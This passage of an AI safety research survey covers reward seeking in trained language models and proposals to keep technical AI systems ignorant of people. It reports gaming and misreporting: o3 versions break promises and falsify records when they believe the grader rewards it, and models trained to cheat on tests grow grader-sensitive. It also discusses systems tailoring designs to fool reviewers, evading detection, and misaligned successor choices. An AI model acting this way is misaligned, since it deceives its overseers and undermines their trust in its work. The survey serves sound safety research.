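$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{developer wants } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model shows the behaviour, the other party wants the opposite in each case, and $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. In the promise-breaking experiment, the late version of o3 had a gap of about 4.2, which means that the swap multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68. For the early version, it only doubled them.

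Before reading the documents, the late model already broke promises about as often as it did when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, so it didn't learn this behavior from them. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly stop. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether the models would falsify records.

They also measured preferences about trivial matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four versions of o3 from different points in the training run, using 14 sets of programming tasks and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. How the versions settled disputes among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive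 to everybody. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks but uncertain in others.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the training had only partly overcome this.

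Models trained to cheat on programming tests also became more sensitive to the grader's preferences. Swapping those preferences changed how often gpt-oss-120b chose a given programming style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the figures were 2 and 15. Learning fixed ways to cheat wouldn't explain this, because the style didn't affect whether the code worked.

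These results fit the idea that a model tracks its grader's wishes rather than its trainers'. A strengthened character could still be part of the explanation if that character tries to please whoever grades its work, but a character with fixed habits would not explain the results.

Some models also seem to keep track of graders without any invented documents. Højmark and colleagues cite two Anthropic reports. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the model was using knowledge of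 how its makers judge it.

Models' writing about graders is a poor guide to how much they depend on graders. In tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, two versions of o3 discussed them in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Models can also often tell tests from real use, so they may behave differently when tested.

The o3 result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the original finding, but it counts against the idea that such training always makes a model favour its grader.

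### How training could favour attention to the grader

Van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If nothing else changes a trait, one round of selection changes its average level $\bar z$ by

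$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, z)}{\bar R}$$

where $R$ is the reward of an attempt, $\bar R$ is the average reward and $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a task, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.009, and the average reward is 0.51, so after one round the share of attempts with such thoughts rises from 10% to about 11.8%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 81% after 20 rounds. It rises because attempts that include these thoughts earn more reward on average, and no step requires the model to infer that its trainers want it to think about graders.

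The study tested the equation on a model learning to solve short maths problems. It tracked three features of the model's activations, one of which initially correlated with correct answers, one with wrong answers and one with neither. This initial correlation was associated with the direction each feature changed, though not with exactly how far or how fast. Even training on purely technical problems can therefore change traits that nobody set out to reward, if those traits happen to correlate with success.

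Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If the 20 rounds in the example above are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, thinking about the grader helps in all of them, so its share still reaches 81%. A trick that gives the same advantage in only one kind of task helps in two rounds, so its share rises from 10% to about 14%.

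*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a very low initial probability of thinking about reward. In the example, if one attempt in a million involved thinking about the grader at first, the same advantage would raise that share to half after about 76 rounds, provided training included enough attempts for such thoughts to occur. If the model had no concept of a grader, the share would start at zero and selection alone could not raise it.

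## Can a system stay ignorant of people if it is given only technical tasks?

Language models learn what a grader is, and much else about people, from human writing. One proposal for safer AI is therefore to train a system only on technical tasks, without that writing, in the hope that it never learns enough about people to fool them. *Thoughts on Human Models* argued for this in 2019, when nearly all practical safety research assumed that a system would model people.

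### What ignorance would achieve

Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network, and its makers are not quite sure it is safe. They test it on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that the makers should be more willing to trust the system with a real city if it has no model of humans.

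Some invented numbers show why. Say that one in five of the system's designs is good, and that human reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, perhaps 10% of its bad designs get past them. The probability that an approved design is good is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

If the system knows what convinces reviewers and tailors its designs to that, perhaps 80% of the bad ones get past. Approval then raises the probability that a design is good only from 0.20 to 0.22, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

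Keeping a system ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem completely. When reviewers reject a design, the makers will probably change the system and try again. If the changes don't improve the system and the makers keep trying until a design passes, they end up with a bad design 31% of the time, compared with 8% if they stop after one attempt. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this a weaker pressure because it acts only between rounds of testing. A system with a model of humans can aim for approval while it works on each design, and in the example the makers would then end up with a bad design 78% of the time.

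The other main argument for keeping a system ignorant of people is that it makes bugs less dangerous. If a programmer gets a sign wrong and the system pursues the opposite of its intended goal, it is better for that goal to be about puzzles than about human welfare. A system that accurately predicts how people respond is also only a small change away from one that uses those predictions to manipulate them. And if a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten those values to get what they want from it.

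Kumar and Garrabrant also worried, more speculatively, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts people who make plans might come to contain something that makes plans of its own. They thought avoiding human models would reduce the second risk only slightly.

### An AI for science and engineering

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discussed how researchers might train such a system. They would give it only abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. He hoped this would also make the system less likely to develop goals, since modelling agents such as humans may encourage a system to become an agent itself.

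Hubinger pointed out that a system reasoning only about science could still build another system that reasons about people. He also expected that the best possible solver of scientific problems would have reasons to act against human interests, so the plan depends on training not producing such a system. Even if the plan worked, the system couldn't help researchers align later AI systems with what people want, and its inventions might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggested using the system for projects that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain in software), but was unsure how far this was possible.

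AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, shows that a narrow system can stay ignorant of people. But that ignorance may not be what makes it safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AlphaFold as easy to control because it has neither autonomy nor generality. It also finds a negligible risk of losing control of a hypothetical self-driving car that is better than any human driver, because the car can only drive. Such a car would not be ignorant of people, since it would have to be very good at predicting pedestrians.

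*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends specialised models for a different reason. A model for analysing structures, trained only on validated physics simulations, can't handle questions from other fields, so it is much less likely to give confident wrong answers to them. A model specialised in contract law would have the same benefit, even though contract law is full of information about people.

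General scientific ability is harder to get without human material. In his 2021 conversation with Scott Garrabrant, Rohin Shah agreed that AlphaFold does technical work without models of humans, but he was inclined to bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without them. Something like evolution would have to produce that ability, when the system could learn it much more easily from people. The AI that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 fits his expectation, since it built on ideas in the mathematical literature. But its success doesn't show that a system couldn't learn to reason without human material, and AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone.

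### Where the human information comes from

Shah began that conversation by saying that a system's place on his scale from 0 to 10 depends mainly on its task and much less on who trains it. People could train a system to do physics without teaching it much about themselves, but a system for sales or marketing has to understand customers.

Garrabrant replied that it matters what the trainers give feedback on. If a program checks a system's finished proofs, each verdict supplies at most one bit and doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. If a mathematician marks each of a proof's 40 steps as promising or not, she supplies up to 40 bits, which depend on her taste, training and patience. Shah agreed and said he hadn't appreciated this before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add only about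 1% to a sales system.

Avoiding such feedback creates another risk, because a system that gets feedback only on its results can reach them in any way that works, including ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant thought this risk and the risk from human models were too different to rank with any confidence.

Since 2019, his main argument had shifted to what overseers can detect. He thought that with 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system meant to think about people is helping or manipulating them. Overseers might therefore be able to enforce a rule against all thinking about people even though they can't enforce one against manipulation. This argument can hold even if the system picks up some information about people. If a protein system contains a few facts about its designer,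 overseers can still treat any elaborate reasoning about her as a sign that something is wrong.

Shah points out that any useful system needs some information about human preferences. This implies a minimum amount, which depends on how rare acceptable results are. If one transit design in a million is acceptable, finding one reliably takes about 20 bits of information about what people will accept. If only one in $10^{30}$ is acceptable, it takes about 100 bits. Somebody has to supply that information through a specification, examples or feedback.

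This is a strong argument against expecting a human-free system to design a good city, but a much weaker one against expecting it to predict protein structures. Prediction also requires a lot of information, but almost all of it is about proteins, because nobody's wishes affect whether a predicted shape is right. Many scientific jobs fall between the two. A proof is valid whatever people want, but a system that decides which theorems are worth proving needs to know what mathematicians find interesting.

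*Thoughts on Human Models* raised the related difficulty that somebody has to turn a vague wish into a precise task that doesn't refer to people. A system that knows less about people is less able to notice what the task leaves out, and inverse reward design can't help without a model of the designer.

Garrabrant and Shah both thought the human-free plan unlikely to work, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Shah thought careful human supervision was likely to succeed, and rated its chances as more than a hundred times better. He would not have put resources into the human-free plan, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales. Garrabrant knew of no plan that he expected to work, so he wanted researchers to keep investigating the human-free plan, whose risks were still poorly understood. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can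 supervise a system's reasoning well enough to catch manipulation, which the conversation didn't settle.

Shah and Garrabrant disagreed less about how capable such a system should be allowed to become. Shah considered it the safer choice for AI somewhat more capable than people, because a system that doesn't know about people can't carry out a plan to betray them. He found it much more frightening at extreme levels of ability, because a system with goals of its own might seek more resources, start learning about the outside world, and quickly find out about the people in it. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on a system's ignorance forever.

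### Keeping facts hidden

Another safety researcher, Paul Christiano, considered in 2021 whether hiding information about people could make AI more honest. He worried about systems that learn to say what a person would say instead of what is true. For example, suppose toxicologists label molecules as safe or toxic, and 5% of their labels are wrong. A system that is always right about toxicity matches only 95% of the labels, so training favours one that also learns the toxicologists' mistakes and can match every label.

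A system that knew nothing about people would have no ready-made human model for this. But Christiano thought some information about people would inevitably get in, because the things people make reflect how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A chemical database, for instance, sorts molecules into groups that chemists find useful. He said moderate leakage might be fine, but that relying on this would make him quite uncomfortable.

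He also said that training a system to answer questions may itself provide enough evidence to work out how people see the world, and that hiding information can't prevent this. In the toxicology example, the system could learn from the wrong labels which kinds of danger the experts overlook, even if it had no other information about the experts and didn't know they were people.

Christiano's most general objection was that hiding information is security through obscurity: it relies on an opponent not finding something out. The facts about human psychology stay the same while AI systems get better at inferring them. He preferred methods that would still work if the system understood people and its own training very well, and would return to hiding information only if the alternatives failed.

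How much the objection matters depends on where the right answers come from. A protein predictor learns to match structures determined by laboratory measurements, so its errors in training teach it more about instruments than about anyone's beliefs. A proof checker's verdicts contain even less information about people's beliefs. Christiano's second route is most dangerous when people's judgements are the standard, and purely technical tasks can often avoid relying on such judgements. The first route is harder to avoid because people still choose the tasks and prepare the data.

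### Knowing what a designer wants and knowing how to fool her

Even successful inference from technical tasks may not give a system much power over people. In the earlier protein example, the system became almost certain of its designer's medical aims, but this would not help it predict whether she checks its work on Fridays. The four kinds of knowledge distinguished earlier would reach such a system in different ways and have different uses:

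| Knowledge | Possible source in protein tasks | Use in misleading the designer |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants from the tasks | The share of disease proteins | Knowing which results would please her |
| What people want in general | Which proteins many laboratories have studied | Little, unless she is typical |
| How people think and make mistakes | Consistent errors in records that people prepared | Knowing which false results people tend to believe |
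| How its makers train and judge it | Which answers score well | Knowing which errors they miss |

The transit argument mostly concerns the last two rows. A system that knows only that its designer wants cures can't tailor a bad result to get past her, because it doesn't know what she would overlook. Leaked goals matter more for Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a reversed sign, since a system can't aim at the opposite of her wishes without some idea of them. But the bug would also have to make the system act on those wishes. If a program scores the system only on the shapes of proteins, reversing the sign of the score would produce bad shapes.

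A system can learn from its scores which errors go unpenalized, even if it doesn't know that a person is involved. This would be enough to exploit a fixed weakness in the checking, but not to talk a suspicious designer out of investigating.

A capable enough system might work out that people exist from technical tasks alone. Disease proteins suggest that some organisms fall ill, and the tasks suggest that somebody is setting them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world" in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025). It argues that an AI can't keep improving at medicine indefinitely without starting to reason about that world.

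MIRI nevertheless expects an AI to become dangerous sooner if it learns programming, AI research, human psychology or game theory than if it learns medicine. It imagines training an AI only on medical facts, after a weaker AI has removed the traces of the people who wrote them down, and possibly getting cures for cancer before the first warning sign. It doesn't expect this to work in practice and recommends that nobody try. MIRI's argument assumes that an AI stops being ignorant of people once it is capable enough, which is close to what Shah said, though neither could say how capable that is.

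A system might also learn to influence people without learning human psychology. An audience member at the 2021 conversation suggested an AI that understands agents in general could attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant was less worried about a system thinking about agents in general than about one thinking about humans, but he still found it worrying. He was unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents in general.

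### Evidence from games, reasoning tests and filtered data

Researchers have trained agents to play cooperative games through self-play, without human data, and then paired them with people. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes earlier agents whose performance dropped dramatically with any partner they couldn't model accurately, such as a human. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) explains that self-play agents act as if their partner plays perfectly or much as they do. These agents coordinated badly with people even though they shared a goal, which suggests that knowing what somebody wants is not enough to predict what they will do.

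But Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that self-play could do much better if the environment kept changing. They first used a small game where two players earn points by standing on different green squares. Agents that always practise on the same board settle on a habit, such as red going up and blue going down, and fail with a partner with the opposite habit. An agent trained on randomly arranged boards scored 0.931 with new partners on a board it had never seen, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

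The researchers then moved to Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare food together in a cramped kitchen. Their program could generate about $10^{17}$ kitchens. After three billion steps of self-play across such kitchens, the agents worked better with real people than agents that had practised with a varied population of partners in a single kitchen. People also rated them as more cooperative than agents trained by any of the other methods. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also report strong results with human partners after training in a family of virtual environments created by blocking off some of the game's states.

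These results complicate Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion that an AI trained in program-generated environments is less likely to develop human models. The agents may have no human model, since staying out of a partner's way is useful whoever the partner is, but they still became good at dealing with people. Manipulation would be harder to learn this way. The Overcooked agents had no reason to learn how to create false beliefs, because they practised with a second player who wanted the same thing, and a system that predicts protein structures has no second player.

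Tests of language models provide weaker evidence about whether technical skill brings social skill. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined whether the step-by-step reasoning that greatly improves models' mathematics and programming also improves their theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel. The benefit was unreliable. Long reasoning was associated with breakdowns, and limiting its length improved the results. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Both papers studied models already trained on a huge amount of text about people. If reasoning doesn't reliably help even these models, skill at proofs alone seems less likely to give a system insight into human minds.

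Another test is whether systems can easily recover knowledge their makers withheld. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a language model's training data. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous abilities through later fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* adds that removing data may work better against complex abilities, such as assisting in weapon development, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text.

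That is encouraging for the human-free plan, because sustained manipulation is a complex ability. But clues about people are harder to filter out than information about biological hazards, because they are spread through nearly everything people make rather than concentrated in certain documents. Models can also combine scattered clues, as when GPT-3.5 identified a hidden city from its distances to other cities. GPT-3.5 had already learned geography, though, and a system trained only on proteins would have to learn about people from nothing. None of these experiments tested whether a system could do that, so the claim that a system could go from inferring its designers' goals to manipulating them remains an argument about future systems, and some evidence suggests it would be difficult for current ones.

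### Understanding people without wanting anything

An alternative is to let a system learn about people but give it no reason to manipulate them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would make predictions without pursuing goals. It could assist researchers and check the actions of other AI systems. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announced a nonprofit to develop the idea, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compared Scientist AI to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

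Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system's training data distinguish the fact that somebody made a claim from whether the claim is true. In the toxicology example, the system would treat "an expert labelled this molecule safe" as an observation and the molecule's actual safety as an unknown to be estimated. It could then predict the experts' mistakes when asked about the experts without repeating them when asked about the molecule. The design is meant to prevent the same failure that worried Christiano, without hiding anything from the system.

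Training also rewards the system only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after people act on its predictions. In the transit example, the system might be able to predict exactly what convinces reviewers, but its training would not have favoured answers that convince them. Finally, a guardrail uses the system's predictions to estimate the risk that releasing an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

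Bengio and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the probability of training a dangerous predictor satisfies

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

All the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they fit the data, and $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

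Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many occasions in a coordinated way. If a disaster required 15 such errors, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 15 would be $10^{-30}$. But a predictor with a hidden goal could make all 15 for the same reason, so they would not be independent. The researchers argue that such predictors are still rare, and that nothing in training directly favours them. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor. The researchers also specify what rewriting the data must achieve, but don't supply a finished method.

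Both plans address the possibility that AI systems pick up human drives by imitating human text. *AI Safety* (2026), a later account of Scientist AI, suggests that such imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other models. A purely technical system avoids the text, while Scientist AI is supposed to learn from it without adopting the goals it expresses. Keeping a system ignorant of people becomes less reliable as the system gets better at inference, whereas Scientist AI fails if training gives it goals that depend on what people do.

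Developers could train a Scientist AI only on protein data. It would have no incentive to exploit any facts about people that leaked into the data. But it would be useless as a guardrail for other AI systems, because recognising a harmful action requires information about what harms people.

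## What reduces the information about people in a technical system, and how can it be measured?

A system that only proves theorems or predicts protein structures can pick up information about people at several points in its development. Designers can reduce the information at each point, but always at some cost:

| Where people come in | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that people wrote | Generate data by program or self-play, or filter what people wrote | The system has to rediscover what people already know |
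| Notation and wording | Rename variables, strip comments, use one standard form | People find the results harder to follow |
| Choice of tasks | Draw tasks at random | Much of the training goes on tasks nobody needs |
| Reward | Score only what a program can check | Goals that nobody can state precisely drop out |
| Feedback | Replace human graders with automatic checkers | Nobody guides how the system reaches its answers |
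| Repeated debugging | Limit how many versions people try | More faults survive |

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that some research on human oversight might still apply if a purely algorithmic system replaced the people who give feedback. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If the question is whether a proof is valid, a program could be the judge.

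### What the remedies cost

Selecting tasks at random hides little about a designer's aims unless she gives up almost all choice over them. In the earlier protein example, a designer with medical aims picked disease proteins 90% of the time and an indifferent one 25% of the time. Suppose the medical designer now picks only one task in ten and draws the rest at random. Disease proteins then make up 31.5% of her tasks. Starting from even odds, a system that knew these rates would need about 580 tasks on average to reach odds of 500 to 1 that she has medical aims, compared with about seven if she picked every task. A system that trains on millions of tasks would still have ample evidence of her aims.

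Automatic checkers are best developed in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language and a program checks every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accepted proof establishes only that one formal statement follows from the axioms. The statement may not mean what its author intended, and it may not be of interest to anyone. Somebody also has to write it. Before two Google DeepMind systems reached a silver-medal score on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, experts translated the problems into formal languages. A checker therefore moves human judgement from marking answers to writing tasks. This usually reduces leakage, because people don't have to give feedback on every step.

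Proofs written for a checker can be almost impossible for people to follow. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Removing the names and comments that help people navigate such a proof would make readers rely on the checker even more.

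Debugging is easy to overlook because it happens between training runs. If engineers train 1,000 versions of a system and keep the one they like best, that choice can add at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information about their tastes. They can add much more if they also rewrite the reward or the tasks after studying each version's mistakes.

### How much human material current systems use

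AlphaZero trained without human games, but the rules of chess define the tasks and the score. AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of protein structures, though scientists chose which proteins to measure.

In mathematics, AlphaGeometry comes close to the human-free design. Google DeepMind trained its language model from scratch on geometry theorems that a program had generated. The model adds points and lines to a figure, and a symbolic engine works out what follows. But people designed the restricted geometric language that AlphaGeometry uses.

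For more general reasoning, the closest attempt still begins with human text. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model invent programming tasks and solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The model sees part of the task and has to work out the rest, and a program that runs Python code checks its answer. To encourage useful tasks, they set the reward for inventing one at 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task the model solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125.

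The resulting models beat others trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and programming tests. However, "zero data" describes only the self-play stage of training, which used no new human examples. Zhao and colleagues used self-play to build on what existing language models, such as Qwen, had already learned from human examples. The gains depended on the starting model. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A Qwen model specialised in programming began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

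The best-documented mathematical results of 2026 also came from general language models. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in eleven days. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. But the proof follows a published human argument, uses the Lean library Mathlib and adapts 106 files from two human projects. Claude also tried to remember particular papers in its reasoning, such as why the prime 5 needs special care in the work of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, who completed the original proof.

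Other provers have similar origins. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes one that uses existing frontier models and can still hold a conversation. The basic agent in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) alternates between a language model that writes proofs and Lean, which checks them. It solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, the same nine that a more elaborate agent had solved. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes using dozens of AI agents to translate a 15,000-page human proof into Lean. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) describes Axiom's prover as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) with further training on Lean.

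The amount of human feedback varied a lot between these projects. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. In the same report, a number theorist said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Cutting the feedback to one prompt would not remove what a model has already learned from that literature.

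None of these provers tests whether a system could do research-level mathematics without human writing. The comparison instead suggests that human material increases with generality:

| System | Source of its tasks | Human material it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The rules of the game |
| AlphaGeometry | A theorem-generating program | A geometric language and its rules |
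| AlphaFold | Proteins that scientists have studied | Measured structures and protein sequences |
| Absolute Zero | The model's own inventions | A language model's training text, including code |
| Claude, in the Fermat project | A human theorem, which agents divided into thousands | Human writing of all kinds, including the relevant papers |

Kumar and Garrabrant foresaw part of the reason. They warned that designers might want to copy some aspects of human thinking to make a system perform well, and that those aspects might also carry information about human preferences.

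### What data filtering achieves

Developers who need human text can try to remove the parts that worry them. The best-measured attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. Another model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the strongest filter deleted any document with at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a classifier in the final training stage to keep harmless documents that the term filter would have deleted.

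When the filtered models had to assess each possible answer on its own, they did no better than guessing on questions about the removed subject. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their knowledge of other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the missing material for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The models largely resisted this training, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either.

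Those 300 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the 550 billion in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could easily train for longer, but they thought good material on biological threats would be expensive to collect. Material for teaching a system about people would be cheap to collect.

The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when it was supplied, answering 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this, but it failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with further training on the subject. A technical system that had learned nothing about people could likewise start using information about them as soon as an engineer pasted an email into a task.

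O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Much of what a system could learn about people is spread even more widely. Suppose 1,000 documents explain a laboratory technique and 100 million show how people respond to flattery. A filter that catches 99% of each would miss 10 documents about the technique and a million about flattery.

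Better filters might remove more of the information about people. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could help censors, explains that keyword filters can remove specific facts fairly easily, but removing abstract concepts takes filters based on language models, which are becoming easier to build. However, a filter that removed everything about human psychology would leave very little text, since even an algebra textbook shows which steps its author expected students to get wrong.

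Researchers have tried the narrower task of filtering out text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the main training data but left in basic facts about AI. They tested the resulting model on scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. On one set of questions, it chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered text. A model trained on unfiltered text plus invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the data, chose the misaligned action 9% of the time.

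Adding text therefore changed behaviour more than removing it did, but it can't help a developer who wants the model to have less information about what people want from AI, because the added documents give it more. False information may not help either. When O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on documents with deliberate errors about biological threats, the models' test scores often rose. The researchers speculated that the documents had drawn the models' attention to biological concepts, which helped them guess.

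### Measuring what a system knows about people

A high score on a test doesn't always reflect knowledge. On the original version of O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. A test of knowledge about people would need similar precautions, and it wouldn't work for a system that only writes proofs.

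Researchers can apply a probe to any network and use an untrained network as the control, as Karvonen did for player skill. The control also mattered for the chessboard, because a probe could identify the contents of about 75% of the squares from an untrained network's activations, compared with 99.6% after training.

Karvonen checked that the chess model used this information by deleting a piece from its internal representation of the board without changing the record of the game. The model's next moves were legal on the altered board 92% of the time, compared with 41% without the edit. But the edit also made other pawns less distinct in the representation. A change in behaviour after an edit may come from accidental damage, so researchers should also try random edits of the same size.

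Developers might go further and train a system to contain no information about people. A second network, the adversary, would be used to extract this information from the system's activations, and training would penalise the system whenever the adversary succeeded. Paul Christiano pointed out that this works only if the adversary hasn't already learned the answers. For example, if it has learned that people tend to miss errors near the end of long proofs, it can answer a question about that correctly without examining the system. Developers could limit the adversary's training or computing power, but then the system might encode the information in a form too complicated for the adversary to decode.

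The difficulty disappears if the fact varies at random. An adversary that must name the result of a coin flip can do better than chance only by finding the result in the system. Christiano noted that this won't work for facts about people in general, because nobody can repeat the training in worlds where people are different. But designers differ from one another, and an experimenter can assign their goals by coin flip.

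### An experiment with randomly assigned aims

An experiment could measure what a system trained only on formal tasks learns about its designers. A program would generate a large pool of logical statements, some useful for checking programs that sort lists and others for checking programs that repair damaged messages. Eighty people would each be assigned one of these two kinds of program to check, by coin toss, and would choose 500 statements for a system to prove.

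The experimenter would first train one network on randomly drawn statements until it could prove simple ones, with a proof checker as its only source of reward and no human text. She would then make 80 copies and train each on one person's choices. Starting from the same network makes the copies' activations easier to compare.

Next, all the copies would process the same new statements. The experimenter would train a probe to predict the designers' aims from the activations of 40 copies, then test it on the other 40. Guessing would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the probe reliably got 90% right, the activations would contain at least 0.53 bits about each designer's aim, out of a possible 1 bit.

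A probe could succeed even if the copies had no notion of a designer, because a network trained on sorting will differ from one trained on damaged messages, whoever or whatever chose the tasks. To control for this, the experimenter would train further copies on statements that a program had picked to match each person's mixture of topics. She could then show both groups a few pairs of unfamiliar statements, marked with the one that person would rather have proved, and test them on new pairs. If the copies trained on a person's own choices needed fewer examples, they would have learned something about that person beyond the mixture of topics.

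She could test whether the copies use the information by letting each one choose which of two equally difficult statements to prove first. If they do use it, removing the activity that the probe relies on should change these choices more than removing a random pattern of the same size, without making the proofs worse.

Changing one condition at a time would show how much each source contributes. In one version, the designers would mark every step of the proofs. In another, they would write the statements in their own notation. In a third, they would pick their favourite of eight trained copies, and that choice could add at most 3 bits.

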